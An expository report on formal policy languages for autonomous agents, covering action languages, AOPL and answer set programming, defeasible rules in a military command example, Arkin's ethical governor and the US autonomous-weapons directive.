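# Formal policies for what autonomous agents may and may not do

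## Agents, states, actions and the vocabulary of norms

A formal policy is a set of logical rules about what an agent may do, may not do and must do in each situation it can encounter. Computing has long used such rules. Kagal, Finin and Joshi list security, system management and network routing among their uses in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, where a typical rule specifies who may print on which printer. More recent work applies the idea to agents that choose their own actions in a changing world. Meyer and Inclezan (2021) give the example in *APIA* of a self-driving car, which should take its passenger to the destination while respecting the law and local custom.

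One language for writing such policies is the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which the computer scientists Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published in 2008. Every AOPL policy refers to a separate description of the agent's world, which covers what can be true there, what the agent can do and what changes when it acts. "Agent" has a broad sense in this literature. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, quotes a textbook by Gelfond and Kahl. The textbook defines an agent as anything that "observes and acts on an environment" in pursuit of goals, which includes even a simple chess program.

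### A robot, two rooms and a door

A robot works in an office and a laboratory connected by one door, which it can lock and unlock from either side. Whether the robot is in the lab and whether the door is locked are both *fluents*, properties of the world that actions can change. A *state* is a complete and consistent assignment of truth values to all the fluents, meaning that each fluent is either true or false but not both. The two fluents here give four states.

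The robot has three actions. It can cross to the other room, lock the door or unlock it. The table gives the state that each action leads to, with a dash where the robot cannot perform the action at all.

| State | cross | lock | unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| office, door unlocked | lab, unlocked | office, locked | – |
| lab, door unlocked | office, unlocked | lab, locked | – |
| office, door locked | – | – | office, unlocked |
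| lab, door locked | – | – | lab, unlocked |

The robot's *transition diagram* is this table drawn as a graph, with the four states as nodes and the six possible moves as labelled arrows. One can follow the arrows to predict the result of a series of actions, or plan by looking for a path to a desired state. For example, if the robot is in the office and the door is locked, it can reach the lab by unlocking the door and then crossing.

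A single action is *elementary*. A *compound* action is a set of elementary actions that the agent performs at the same time, and it may be possible even when its parts are not possible separately. *Answer Set Programming* (Lifschitz 2019) describes a robot with two grippers that swaps the top blocks of two towers. Neither move is possible alone, because each block has to go where the other one was. An *event* is a pair consisting of a state and the action that the agent takes in it. A policy classifies events because whether an action is allowed can depend on the state. If the rules for the office differ from the rules for the lab, for example, knowing that the robot unlocked the door is not enough to classify what it did.

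Nobody draws these diagrams by hand for a realistic domain, since ten true-or-false fluents already allow 1,024 states. Researchers describe the diagram in an *action language* instead, a small formal language for the effects of actions. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *Action Languages*, define several. In their notation the robot's actions take four lines:

    cross causes in_lab if ¬in_lab
    cross causes ¬in_lab if in_lab
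    lock causes locked
    unlock causes ¬locked

The sign ¬ means "it is false that". These lines give the *direct effects* of each action. Other lines, such as `nonexecutable cross if locked`, state preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform an action. Similar lines rule out locking a locked door and unlocking an unlocked one.

*Indirect effects* require a different kind of law, which relates fluents to each other and mentions no action. Gelfond and Lifschitz give the example of a spring-loaded suitcase with two latches and a law that the suitcase is open whenever both latches are up. If the second latch is already up and someone flips the first, the latch moves as a direct effect and the suitcase opens as an indirect effect. The three fluents have eight combinations, but the law rules out "both latches up, suitcase closed", which leaves seven possible states.

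That leaves everything the action does not touch. Crossing the room should not unlock the door or lock it, and a person reading the four lines above takes this for granted. A computer does not. In Lifschitz's first attempt at a program for moving three blocks, the rules fix the new place of the block that moves, and the program then assigns the other two blocks no location whatever. This is the *frame problem*, and the usual cure is the law of *inertia*: a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. In one of the languages that Gelfond and Lifschitz define, a single equation combines inertia with both kinds of effect. Action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′* exactly when

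    s′ = Cn( E(a, s) ∪ (s ∩ s′) )

Here *E(a, s)* is the set of direct effects of *a* in *s*, *s ∩ s′* contains the facts that do not change, and *Cn* adds the facts that follow from the laws relating fluents. Because the new state *s′* appears on both sides, the equation is used to test candidates for it. Suppose the robot crosses from the office to the lab while the door is unlocked. The candidate "in the lab, door unlocked" passes, because the action puts the robot in the lab and the door stays unlocked by inertia. The candidate "in the lab, door locked" fails, because nothing on the right-hand side accounts for the door being locked.

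### What an agent can do and what it may do

Everything so far concerns what the robot *can* do. Suppose the policy now includes a rule that the robot is not permitted to unlock the door, perhaps because someone locked it for a reason the robot does not know. The rule changes nothing in the table. A robot at the locked door can still unlock it, and the door will then be unlocked, but doing so now violates the policy.

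Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, separates physical possibility from permission by defining an event as a physically possible state paired with an action that is physically executable in it. A policy therefore classifies only things that could happen. Kagal and colleagues make the same separation in their language, Rei. They describe printing a page as an action that requires a cartridge and some paper in the printer and leaves one sheet fewer. A separate statement specifies whether an employee has the right to print.

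If an engineer writes the prohibition as a precondition that makes unlocking impossible, a planner using that description cannot unlock the door even in an emergency. On the robot's diagram, this deletes two of the six arrows and leaves both locked states with no way out. If a technician collapses in the lab while the door is locked, the planner will find no route and give the same output as if the door were welded shut. Meyer and Inclezan make this complaint about an earlier agent architecture, which had no notion of policy. Its designers could leave the rules out, in which case the agent ignored them, or code them as impossible actions, in which case it obeyed even where obedience did harm. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) points to rescue work as a setting where the goal may be out of reach without breaking some rule. It also gives a reason for modelling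 violations outside emergencies, which is that policymakers may want to simulate people, and people break rules.

Modelling forbidden actions as impossible also prevents the model from recording violations. When Lifschitz encodes a sequence that contains an impossible move, the program has no solution. So if the robot does unlock the door, through a fault or because a person overrides it, a model in which unlocking is impossible cannot represent the day's log. An auditor would get a contradiction instead of "violation at step one". The presence or absence of an arrow also gives only two options, while a policy needs at least three verdicts on an action, since the rules may permit it, forbid it or not mention it.

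For some rules, the designer wants absolute obedience. A planner can guarantee it by discarding every plan that contains a forbidden action. Deleting forbidden actions from the diagram is a simple way to achieve the same thing, but keeping them there lets the planner distinguish forbidden actions from impossible ones.

### Permission, prohibition, obligation, dispensation

Four terms cover most of what a policy contains. Kagal and colleagues illustrate each with an everyday case.

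A *permission* allows an agent to perform an action, such as a policy that all employees of a university may use a certain printer. A *prohibition* forbids an action, such as a policy that students may not use the faculty printer. An *obligation* requires an action, usually under some condition, as when a company's employees must display their badges while at work. A *dispensation* releases the agent from an obligation, as when a man no longer has to pay alimony because his former wife has remarried.

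Inclezan applies the same four terms to AOPL, which has a form of rule for each. Permissions and prohibitions together make up the *authorizations*. The remaining rules impose obligations or release the agent from them. An AOPL obligation can also require the agent to refrain from something.

These terms are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. A dispensation from locking the door means that the robot need not lock it, but leaves open whether it may. Permission to cross does not give the robot a reason to cross. The hardest pair to distinguish is "not permitted to unlock" and "obliged not to unlock", which most English speakers would use interchangeably. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission, commonly treats them as equivalent, but AOPL does not. Tummala and Inclezan believe that Gelfond and Lobo left out this link to allow for different interpretations,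 and show that two extra rules can restore it. Without a link of this kind, a careless author can write a policy that both requires and forbids an action in the same state.

An agent under an obligation, like one under a prohibition, is still physically able to disobey. This is unusually clear in the policy language Rei, where an obligation can include the consequences of meeting it and of not meeting it, and the agent is left to compare the two.

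The word "policy" has a second established meaning. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards, a policy is a function from states to actions, which determines what the agent does next. Rules about permission specify which actions are allowed without selecting one. In the office with the door unlocked, the rules may allow the robot to cross, lock up or stand still, and something else has to choose. Because both meanings are relevant when a reinforcement-learning agent is given rules to follow, this report uses *policy* only for the rules and calls the function a *learned strategy*.

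### Answer set programming

Gelfond and Lobo give AOPL its exact meaning by translating each policy into *answer set programming* (ASP), a form of logic programming. An ASP program describes what counts as a solution and leaves the search to a solver; a widely used one is clingo, from the University of Potsdam. The program consists of rules, and each rule has a head and a body with the sign `:-` between them, which reads "if". Here are two rules, the second with no body:

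    permitted(cross) :- unlocked(door).
    unlocked(door).

The first means that the robot may cross if the door is unlocked. The second states the fact that the door is unlocked. The solver uses both to compute one *answer set*, the set of conclusions that the program supports: `unlocked(door)` and `permitted(cross)`.

The textbook by Gelfond and Kahl, as Lierler quotes it, describes an answer set as the beliefs of a reasoner who follows three principles. The reasoner believes the head of any rule whose body they believe, believes no contradictions, and believes nothing that the rules do not force them to believe. The third principle keeps `permitted(lock)` out of the answer set above, because no rule supports it, even though adding it would break no rule.

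Rules in ASP also can be applied in only one direction. In classical logic, "if the door is unlocked, crossing is permitted" implies "if crossing is not permitted, the door is not unlocked". ASP does not support this inference, which suits policies because a prohibition on crossing should not imply that the door is locked.

ASP has two kinds of negation, and much of what follows depends on the difference. *Classical negation*, written as a minus sign in clingo, means that something is known to be false. *Default negation*, written as `not`, means only that it is not known to be true. Lifschitz gives the example of an election with five candidates, where two have won, two have lost, and the result for the fifth is still open. The program contains `-elected` for the two losers and neither `elected` nor `-elected` for the fifth candidate, so `-elected` holds for two people and `not elected`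 holds for three.

The choice between them can matter a good deal. Compare two ways of letting the robot into the lab when nobody is there:

    permitted(cross) :- -occupied(lab).
    permitted(cross) :- not occupied(lab).

Suppose the motion sensor breaks, so the program has no information about the lab. The first rule then yields nothing, but the second yields a permission simply because the sensor is broken. AOPL avoids this problem by working from complete states, in which every fluent is true or false, but whoever fills in the state must then decide which value to give a fluent when its sensor is broken.

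For permissions themselves the gap stays open, and on purpose. A policy may support `permitted(lock)`, or `-permitted(lock)`, or neither. An author who dislikes the third outcome can close the gap with a rule such as

    -permitted(lock) :- not permitted(lock).

which forbids locking unless some other rule allows it. This is a *closed-world assumption*: whatever is not known to be true counts as false. The mirror image, which permits locking unless some rule forbids it, is just as easy to write. AOPL imposes neither.

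A program can have one answer set, none or several. The two-line program about crossing has one. Add the fact `-permitted(cross)` and it has none, since any set that satisfied all three rules would contain a contradiction. For two answer sets, take a pair of rules that each hold unless the other prevails:

    permitted(cross) :- not -permitted(cross).
    -permitted(cross) :- not permitted(cross).

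The formal definition, which Lierler sets out, explains the result. We start by guessing a consistent set of conclusions. We then remove every rule whose `not` part the guess contradicts, and delete the `not` parts from the remaining rules. The guess is an answer set if it equals the smallest set that satisfies what is left. If we guess `permitted(cross)`, the second rule is removed and the first becomes the fact `permitted(cross)`, so the smallest set equals the guess. If we guess `-permitted(cross)`, the first rule is removed and the second becomes a fact, so that guess is also an answer set. The empty guess fails because both rules become facts, and the empty set satisfies neither.

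Tummala and Inclezan describe this situation as the typical ambiguous policy, in which two rules of thumb conflict and the policy's author has not ranked them. A program *entails* a conclusion when the conclusion belongs to every answer set. The ambiguous program entails neither that the robot may cross nor that it may not. The same is true of a policy that never mentions crossing, although the two cases are different.

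Planning makes deliberate use of multiple answer sets. Lifschitz writes one group of rules that lets any action occur at each step, and another that computes the effects, including inertia. He then adds a *constraint*, a rule with an empty head, which eliminates every answer set that satisfies its body. If the body is "the goal does not hold at the end", each remaining answer set is a working plan. With the robot in the office, the door locked and two steps available, the robot can either unlock the door and lock it again, or unlock it and cross. If the goal is to reach the lab, only the second sequence remains, whether or not the robot has permission to touch the lock.

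## Military command as the motivating case

Gelfond and Lobo introduced AOPL with a small policy about who may lead a military mission. In English it has three rules:

- An officer may not command a mission that the same officer authorized.
- A colonel may command a mission that the same colonel authorized.
- A military observer may never authorize a mission.

Security engineers call the idea behind the officer rule *separation of duty*. A company applies it when one employee approves a payment and another sends it, so that nobody can do both. The colonel rule makes an exception for a senior rank, and the observer rule bars people who are there to watch from taking part in the decision. A clerk could apply all three rules with a personnel file and a stack of signed orders, but a program needs much more spelled out.

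### What the three rules need from a formal language

The rules concern ranks and positions, so the language needs *roles*. With 200 officers and 50 missions there are 10,000 pairs of officer and mission, and a single rule with one variable for the officer and one for the mission covers them all. The program must also include the relations between roles, such as the fact that every colonel is an officer. Without that fact, the officer rule will not apply to colonels, and the exception for colonels will have nothing to override.

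A policy can bar an officer from taking command today because of an order the officer signed last week, but a state contains only what is true now. The usual solution is a fluent such as "officer c has authorized mission m", which becomes true when the officer authorizes the mission and stays true by inertia. If the officer later withdraws the signature and this makes the fluent false, the ban on taking command disappears. A policy author who wants the ban to last needs a different fluent, "has ever authorized", which no action makes false.

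Other languages let a rule refer to the past directly. In an example from *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, by Craven, Lobo and colleagues, Alice may delete a classified file from her device if she notified its supplier ten minutes earlier and the supplier has not asked her to keep it.

The order of events matters too. In the version of the policy that Inclezan works with, the officer rule applies to the act of *assuming* command. An officer who takes command first and authorizes the mission afterwards therefore breaks none of the three rules, despite being both the commander and the authorizer. Preventing this requires either another rule or a description of the world in which nobody can take command of an unauthorized mission.

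Two conflicting rules apply to a colonel who has authorized a mission. People reading the rules in English treat the colonel rule as an exception and hardly notice the conflict. But if both rules are *strict*, meaning that they have no exceptions, a program derives a contradiction. Gelfond and Lobo therefore made both rules *defeasible*, meaning that they normally hold but allow exceptions, and added a statement that the colonel rule takes priority. Without that statement, the policy would be ambiguous. A policy writer could instead put "officers other than colonels" in the officer rule, but would then have to rewrite it for every new exception.

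Inclezan objects that Gelfond and Lobo's repair makes the engineer guess what the policy's author meant, and would rather have software show the author the conflict. The guess is easy here, but it would be much riskier in a long policy on a subject the engineer does not know well.

"Never" in the observer rule means an absolute ban, so Gelfond and Lobo keep the rule strict. AOPL allows preferences only between defeasible rules, so no preference can override it. If someone later adds a defeasible rule that generals may authorize missions, a general serving as an observer still may not. If the new rule is also strict, the policy is contradictory for that general.

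This short policy has large gaps. It does not give a captain permission to command a mission that someone else authorized, and it does not give anyone permission to authorize a mission. If a designer filled these gaps with a closed-world assumption, no one would be allowed to authorize a mission, and the army could not act.

### From computer networks to coalition forces

The terms "authorization" and "obligation" in AOPL's name come from the management of computer networks. In *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari trace *policy-based management* to research from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Large systems had become hard to administer, and their managers needed to change how they behaved without shutting them down. Policies let managers do this without rewriting code or relying on the cooperation of the component under control. Managers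 used authorization policies mainly for security, and obligation policies mainly to keep the network configured and running well.

Lobo came from this tradition. At Bell Labs in the 1990s he worked on a language whose rules map a series of events to the actions that should follow, which makes them obligations in the sense used here. Gelfond came from logic programming, where he and Lifschitz had defined the semantics behind ASP in 1988. AOPL combines the two lines of work. Bradshaw and colleagues say logic-based languages are expressive and suit automatic analysis, but complain that they require a strong mathematical background and do not always produce efficient programs. They rate Ponder, a rule language from Imperial College London, as the most influential and widely deployed of the rule-based languages.

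Military networks have the added problem that several levels of command set rules for the same system. *Dynamic Adaptation of Access Control Policies* (Bharadwaj and Baras, 2003), presented at a conference on military communications, describes software that combines the access requirements from each level into one policy. Where requirements conflict, the software satisfies those with higher priority at the expense of the rest. Gelfond and Lobo also use priority, but they give it to the colonel rule because it is an exception, regardless of who wrote it.

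In a coalition, forces from several countries also have to share information. *Policy Refinement*, by Craven, Lobo and colleagues at Imperial College and IBM, uses a scenario of this kind. One of its policies requires every platoon's communications officers to file a daily summary with their division within an hour of a reminder. Another permits communications officers to file reports to their platoons within five minutes of a notification.

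A computer cannot enforce "file a report" directly, because filing is not one of the operations it performs. A rule therefore breaks the task into two steps, in which a soldier sends the report to two of the unit's report stores and then copies it to a backup server. The software turns the permission to file into a permission to send and a permission to back up, and withholds the second until both copies have been sent. When there are several ways to do a task, a permission covers all of them, a prohibition rules out all of them, and an obligation requires only one.

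The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence jointly sponsored work at Imperial on formal reasoning about actions, through the International Technology Alliance programme. In 2007, a year before AOPL appeared, Lobo and the Imperial group published a paper on policy analysis at the programme's annual conference. The worked examples in the papers by Craven and colleagues concern reports, meetings, classified files and backup servers, which suggests a practical interest in running shared networks and controlling who sees what, and very little interest in weapons.

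KAoS, a set of policy services from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, had a wider range. Administrators write authorizations and obligations in a graphical tool, the software checks them for conflicts, and a component outside the agent, called the Guard, enforces them. The rules can therefore constrain a robot even if its own software does not represent policies. The institute tried this with mixed teams of people and robots. In one exercise, one of these teams searched a Navy pier for an intruder while policies regulated how its members coordinated.

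Bradshaw and colleagues say that several government agencies and private organizations funded KAoS. Donnelly, Madden and colleagues describe one military application, an Air Force Research Laboratory system for sharing battlefield information, in *Dynamic policy enforcement in JBI information management services*. They wanted to prevent the errors that occur when staff translate one English policy into many low-level access and configuration settings. KAoS replaces those settings with fewer rules that stay closer to the English.

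### Rules of engagement and the ethical governor

*Rules of engagement* are orders that specify when, where and how military forces may use force. Some would be easy to write in AOPL, such as a ban on firing within a certain distance of a hospital, which can be checked with a map and a position. Others are harder because they depend on whether a person shows hostile intent, or on whether an attack is *proportionate*. Under the law of war, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The officer rules are easier to apply because they depend on rank and past authorizations, which are on record.

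The best-known attempt to program such rules is the *ethical governor* of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described it in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), with funding from the US Army Research Office. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes actions, and blocks the weapon from firing unless the proposed action passes every check.

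The program first converts sensor readings and mission data into logical statements about the target and its surroundings. It then checks the prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it would violate any of them. Next it checks for an obligation, meaning at least one rule that *requires* force against this target. An attack that is merely not forbidden is still blocked. If the attack passes both tests, the program checks proportionality by searching the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to succeed and keeps the estimated damage to civilians and their property within a limit. The limit is higher for more important targets. If the program finds no such combination, the robot does not fire.

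Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation with an unmanned aircraft. One scenario was based on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and US forces did not attack. In the simulation, the governor blocked the strike because the fighters were in a cemetery. Another scenario tested how the governor chose a weapon and a release position to limit damage to nearby buildings. The tests showed that the program applied its rules as intended, but not that a robot would recognize a funeral, because the simulation supplied the identity of the people and the nature of the site.

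Critics of the whole approach argue that hostile intent and proportionality are judgments that no sensor reading can settle. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls human judgment essential for ensuring compliance with international humanitarian law. In terms of fluents, the objection is that the rules apply only after the hard part, which is deciding whether a fluent is true. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, whether "the driver is hostile" is true has to be settled first, and the driver may be attacking or may have misunderstood a signal. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because it requires weighing lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Arkin's program compares estimated damage with a limit, but most of the judgment lies in choosing that limit, which someone still has to do.

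Arkin replied that robots should be compared with human soldiers. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. A robot feels no fear or anger, and since it does not need to protect itself, its designers can have it hold fire whenever there is doubt. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that human judgment in war is reliably good. It is a much weaker answer to the objection about fluents, because a robot without fear or anger can still misread the driver.

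A more promising reply leaves the judgment to a person and has the policy refer to the result. "The commander has found this attack proportionate" is a fluent of the same type as "officer c has authorized mission m". The rules can then require that someone of the right rank made the finding, though they cannot check that it was correct. The finding can also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the original decision still applies to a search for each one. A policy can limit the problem by making approvals expire after a set time or outside a set area.

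### What the US directive requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, the weapon can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban these weapons or require a formal policy or anything like Arkin's governor.

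Several other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Operators need clear information about the weapon's status and a clear procedure for switching off its functions. The people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

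Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The exceptions include weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Like the officer policy, this part of the directive has a general rule and a list of exceptions, and it would be fairly easy to translate into AOPL.

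The word "appropriate" would not translate into a formal policy, because it gives a designer no condition to test. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a US government paper from 2018 that calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every situation. Human Rights Watch faults the department for keeping the ambiguity when it revised the directive in 2023. The flexibility has some justification, since a missile defence system has seconds to react and a planned strike may allow hours.

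CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the 2023 text was still in force on June 5, 2026, when a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also requires that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft also prohibits the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a prohibition that, like the rule for military observers, has no exceptions.

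## Writing permissions and prohibitions as logical rules

AOPL has nine forms of statement, and the officer policy needs four of them. Eight of the nine are rules, which permit an action, forbid it, impose an obligation or lift one. Each kind of rule has a strict and a defeasible version.

| | Strict rule | Defeasible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | `permitted(e) if cond` | `d: normally permitted(e) if cond` |
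| Prohibition | `¬permitted(e) if cond` | `d: normally ¬permitted(e) if cond` |
| Obligation | `obl(h) if cond` | `d: normally obl(h) if cond` |
| Dispensation | `¬obl(h) if cond` | `d: normally ¬obl(h) if cond` |

Here *e* is an elementary action and *cond* is the condition under which the rule applies. The *h* in the obligation rules is a *happening*, which is either an elementary action or its negation. So `obl(lock)` requires the robot with the two rooms to lock the door, and `obl(¬lock)` requires it not to lock the door. The letter *d* is a label that other statements can use to refer to the rule. The ninth form, `prefer(d1, d2)`, gives rule d1 priority over rule d2.

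Tummala and Inclezan point out that "strict" means only that a rule has no exceptions, though it is easy to misread as "must never be broken". An agent can violate both strict and defeasible rules, and breaking a defeasible rule when no exception applies is still a violation.

Inclezan reproduces the encoding that Gelfond and Lobo chose for the officer policy. The officer rule, labelled d1, is a defeasible prohibition:

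    d1(C,M): normally ¬permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if authorized(C,M)

The colonel rule, labelled d2, is a defeasible permission:

    d2(C,M): normally permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if colonel(C)

The other two lines give the colonel rule priority and state the observer rule, which is strict and has no label:

    prefer(d2(C,M), d1(C,M))
    ¬permitted(authorize_comm(C,M)) if observer(C)

The capital letters C and M are variables that stand for any commander and any mission. They also appear in the rule labels, so each rule has a separately named copy for every pair of commander and mission. The preference therefore ranks only copies that concern the same commander and mission. Because C covers commanders of every rank, the officer rule applies to colonels without a separate statement that colonels are officers.

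The formal colonel rule is broader than the English one. The English rule permits a colonel to command a mission that the same colonel authorized, but the formal rule permits a colonel to command any mission. Adding `authorized(C,M)` to the formal rule's condition would make the two agree. Without it, the formal rule explicitly permits a colonel to command a mission that someone else authorized, a case the English rule does not address. This kind of mistake is easy to make and hard to notice because both rules give the same answer when the colonel did authorize the mission, which is the case the rule's author had in mind.

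The officer policy contains no obligations. To illustrate them, Inclezan adds a rule that an officer must command a mission if a superior orders it:

    obl(assume_comm(C,M)) if ordered_by_superior(C,M)

### What a condition may contain

A rule's condition is a set of *literals* (simple statements or their negations), and the rule applies when all of them hold. If the set is empty, the rule always applies. Most conditions refer to fluents, such as whether an officer has authorized a mission, or to fixed facts, such as who is a colonel. Conditions can also compare numbers. For example, one of Tummala and Inclezan's traffic rules normally forbids driving more than 5 miles per hour over the limit on roads where the limit is below 55.

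Conditions may also mention actions. For example, a policy could require a forklift to sound its horn if it reverses. A state does not include actions, so whoever applies this rule has to give the program both the state and what the forklift is doing.

A condition can mention anything except a preference, including other permissions and obligations. For example, an army could oblige officers to read a mission's file if they have permission to command the mission.

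Conditions allow only classical negation, so a policy author can write "if the officer has not authorized the mission" but not "if no rule permits this". The author can still adopt the closed-world assumption, which forbids whatever the policy does not permit, by writing a defeasible prohibition with an empty condition. The translation into ASP shows why this works.

### From policy to program

Strict rules are simple to translate. The part before "if" becomes the head of an ASP rule, and the condition becomes its body:

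    -permitted(authorize_comm(C,M)) :- observer(C).

A defeasible rule needs two more parts in the body, which make room for exceptions. The rule `d: normally permitted(e) if cond` becomes

    permitted(e) :- cond, not ab(d), not -permitted(e).

This reads: *e* is permitted if the condition holds, nothing shows that rule *d* is subject to an exception, and nothing shows that *e* is forbidden. The name `ab` is short for "abnormal". Both additions use default negation, so the rule applies unless the program has a reason to stop it. A defeasible prohibition has the same form with the signs reversed:

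    -permitted(e) :- cond, not ab(d), not permitted(e).

Defeasible obligations and dispensations follow the same pattern, with `obl` in place of `permitted`.

ASP programmers wrote general rules with exceptions in this way before AOPL existed, and they call such a rule a *default*. Kahl, who wrote the textbook on ASP with Gelfond, gives the example that parents normally care about their children. Suppose John and Alice are Sam's parents, and the program also has a strict rule that John does not care about his children. The program then concludes, without contradiction, that Alice cares about Sam and John does not.

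John is what Kahl calls a *strong exception*, because the program derives the opposite of the default. The final part of the translated rule, `not -permitted(e)`, handles such cases. It also lets strict rules override defeasible ones without a stated preference. For example, when a general serves as an observer, the strict observer rule gives `-permitted`, which blocks any defeasible permission for generals.

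A *weak exception* only stops the default from applying and leaves the question open. The part `not ab(d)` handles these. AOPL's preferences work in this way, and the statement `prefer(d2, d1)` becomes

    ab(d1) :- cond2.

where `cond2` is the condition of d2. When the condition of the preferred rule holds, the other rule is abnormal and does not apply. The exception has to attach to d1, the rule that gives way. If a programmer wrote `ab(d2)` by mistake, the colonel rule would cancel itself whenever its own condition held, and colonels would be unable to command the missions they authorized. The preference would then do the exact opposite of what it was for.

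Kahl's general recipe for weak exceptions is more cautious than AOPL's. It cancels the default unless the program derives that the exception does not hold, whereas AOPL cancels it only if the exception holds. For fluents, the two give the same result because every fluent in an AOPL state is either true or false.

Now take the defeasible prohibition with an empty condition, `d0: normally ¬permitted(e)`. Its translation is

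    -permitted(e) :- not ab(d0), not permitted(e).

This is the closed-world rule with exceptions allowed. Any strict permission overrides it automatically, but a defeasible permission does so only if the author states that the permission takes priority over d0. A long policy therefore needs one such preference for every defeasible permission, and each one the author forgets leaves a conflict unresolved.

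To find the verdicts for a particular state, one adds the facts of that state to the translated policy and runs the solver.

### A colonel who has authorized the mission

Suppose c is a colonel who has authorized mission m. The state then includes the facts `colonel(c)` and `authorized(c,m)`. Whether c may take command depends on how the author wrote the officer and colonel rules.

If both rules are strict, the program contains

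    -permitted(assume_comm(c,m)) :- authorized(c,m).
    permitted(assume_comm(c,m)) :- colonel(c).
    authorized(c,m).
    colonel(c).

Both bodies hold, so any answer set would have to contain both heads. The heads contradict each other, so the program has no answer set. An answer set covers the whole state, including every commander and every mission, so the solver cannot give a usable verdict on this colonel or anyone else while the contradiction lasts. A military observer who asks to authorize a different mission gets no answer either, even though the observer rule is clear.

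If both rules are defeasible and the policy has no preference, their translations are

    -permitted(assume_comm(c,m)) :- authorized(c,m),
        not ab(d1(c,m)), not permitted(assume_comm(c,m)).
    permitted(assume_comm(c,m)) :- colonel(c),
        not ab(d2(c,m)), not -permitted(assume_comm(c,m)).

Both conditions hold, and no rule in the program has `ab` in its head, so both `not ab` parts succeed. This leaves two rules, each of which holds unless the other prevails. As with the robot that was both permitted and forbidden to cross, there are two answer sets, one permitting the colonel to take command and the other forbidding it.

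The preference for the colonel rule adds one line:

    ab(d1(c,m)) :- colonel(c).

Since c is a colonel, every answer set must now contain `ab(d1(c,m))`. We can test the two candidates with the procedure for checking a guess, starting with the guess that command is permitted. We remove the officer rule because its body contains `not ab(d1(c,m))` and the guess contains `ab(d1(c,m))`. We keep the colonel rule but remove its `not` conditions, which leaves "permitted if c is a colonel". The smallest set that satisfies the remaining rules contains the permission, so it matches the guess.

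The guess that command is forbidden fails. The officer rule is removed for the same reason as before, and the colonel rule is removed because the guess contains `-permitted(assume_comm(c,m))`. No remaining rule supports the prohibition, so the smallest set does not contain it. A guess that contains neither a permission nor a prohibition also fails, because the colonel rule then stays and produces a permission. The program therefore has exactly one answer set, in which the colonel may take command.

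The preference does not affect a captain who authorized the mission. A captain is not a colonel, so the program never derives `ab(d1)` for that captain, and the officer rule forbids them to take command.

### Consistent and categorical policies

Gelfond and Lobo call a policy *consistent* if its translation has at least one answer set in every state, and *categorical* if its translation has exactly one answer set in every state.

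With two strict rules, the officer policy is inconsistent. It works in any state where no colonel has authorized a mission, but "every state" in the definition means that a single bad state is enough to fail. The defeasible version without a preference is consistent but not categorical. The version with the preference is categorical, which we can confirm by going through the four kinds of case that a state can contain:

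| | Authorized the mission | Did not authorize it |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel | may take command | may take command |
| Any other officer | may not take command | no verdict |

The two rules apply together only in the cell for colonels who authorized the mission, where the preference determines which rule prevails. The strict observer rule is about authorizing missions, and no other rule conflicts with it.

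Consistency depends on the agent's world as well as on the rules. If an army's procedures made it impossible for a colonel to authorize a mission, the transition diagram would contain no state in which one had done so, and even the two strict rules would form a consistent policy. Extending the description of the world, for example by letting colonels authorize missions, can make a policy inconsistent without any change to its rules.

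Each independent unsettled conflict doubles the number of answer sets. If three colonels have each authorized one mission and the policy contains no preference, the program has eight answer sets. With ten colonels it has 1,024. This is a practical reason to want a categorical policy. Tummala and Inclezan go further and regard ambiguity as a sign of a flaw in the policy's design. An author who wants to give the colonel a choice can use a plain permission instead of leaving a conflict open, since a colonel who may take command is free to decline.

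A policy can pass the test without being good. The policy is categorical even though the bottom right cell of the table has no verdict. A policy with no rules is also categorical, because its translation has exactly one answer set in each state, containing that state's facts and no verdicts.

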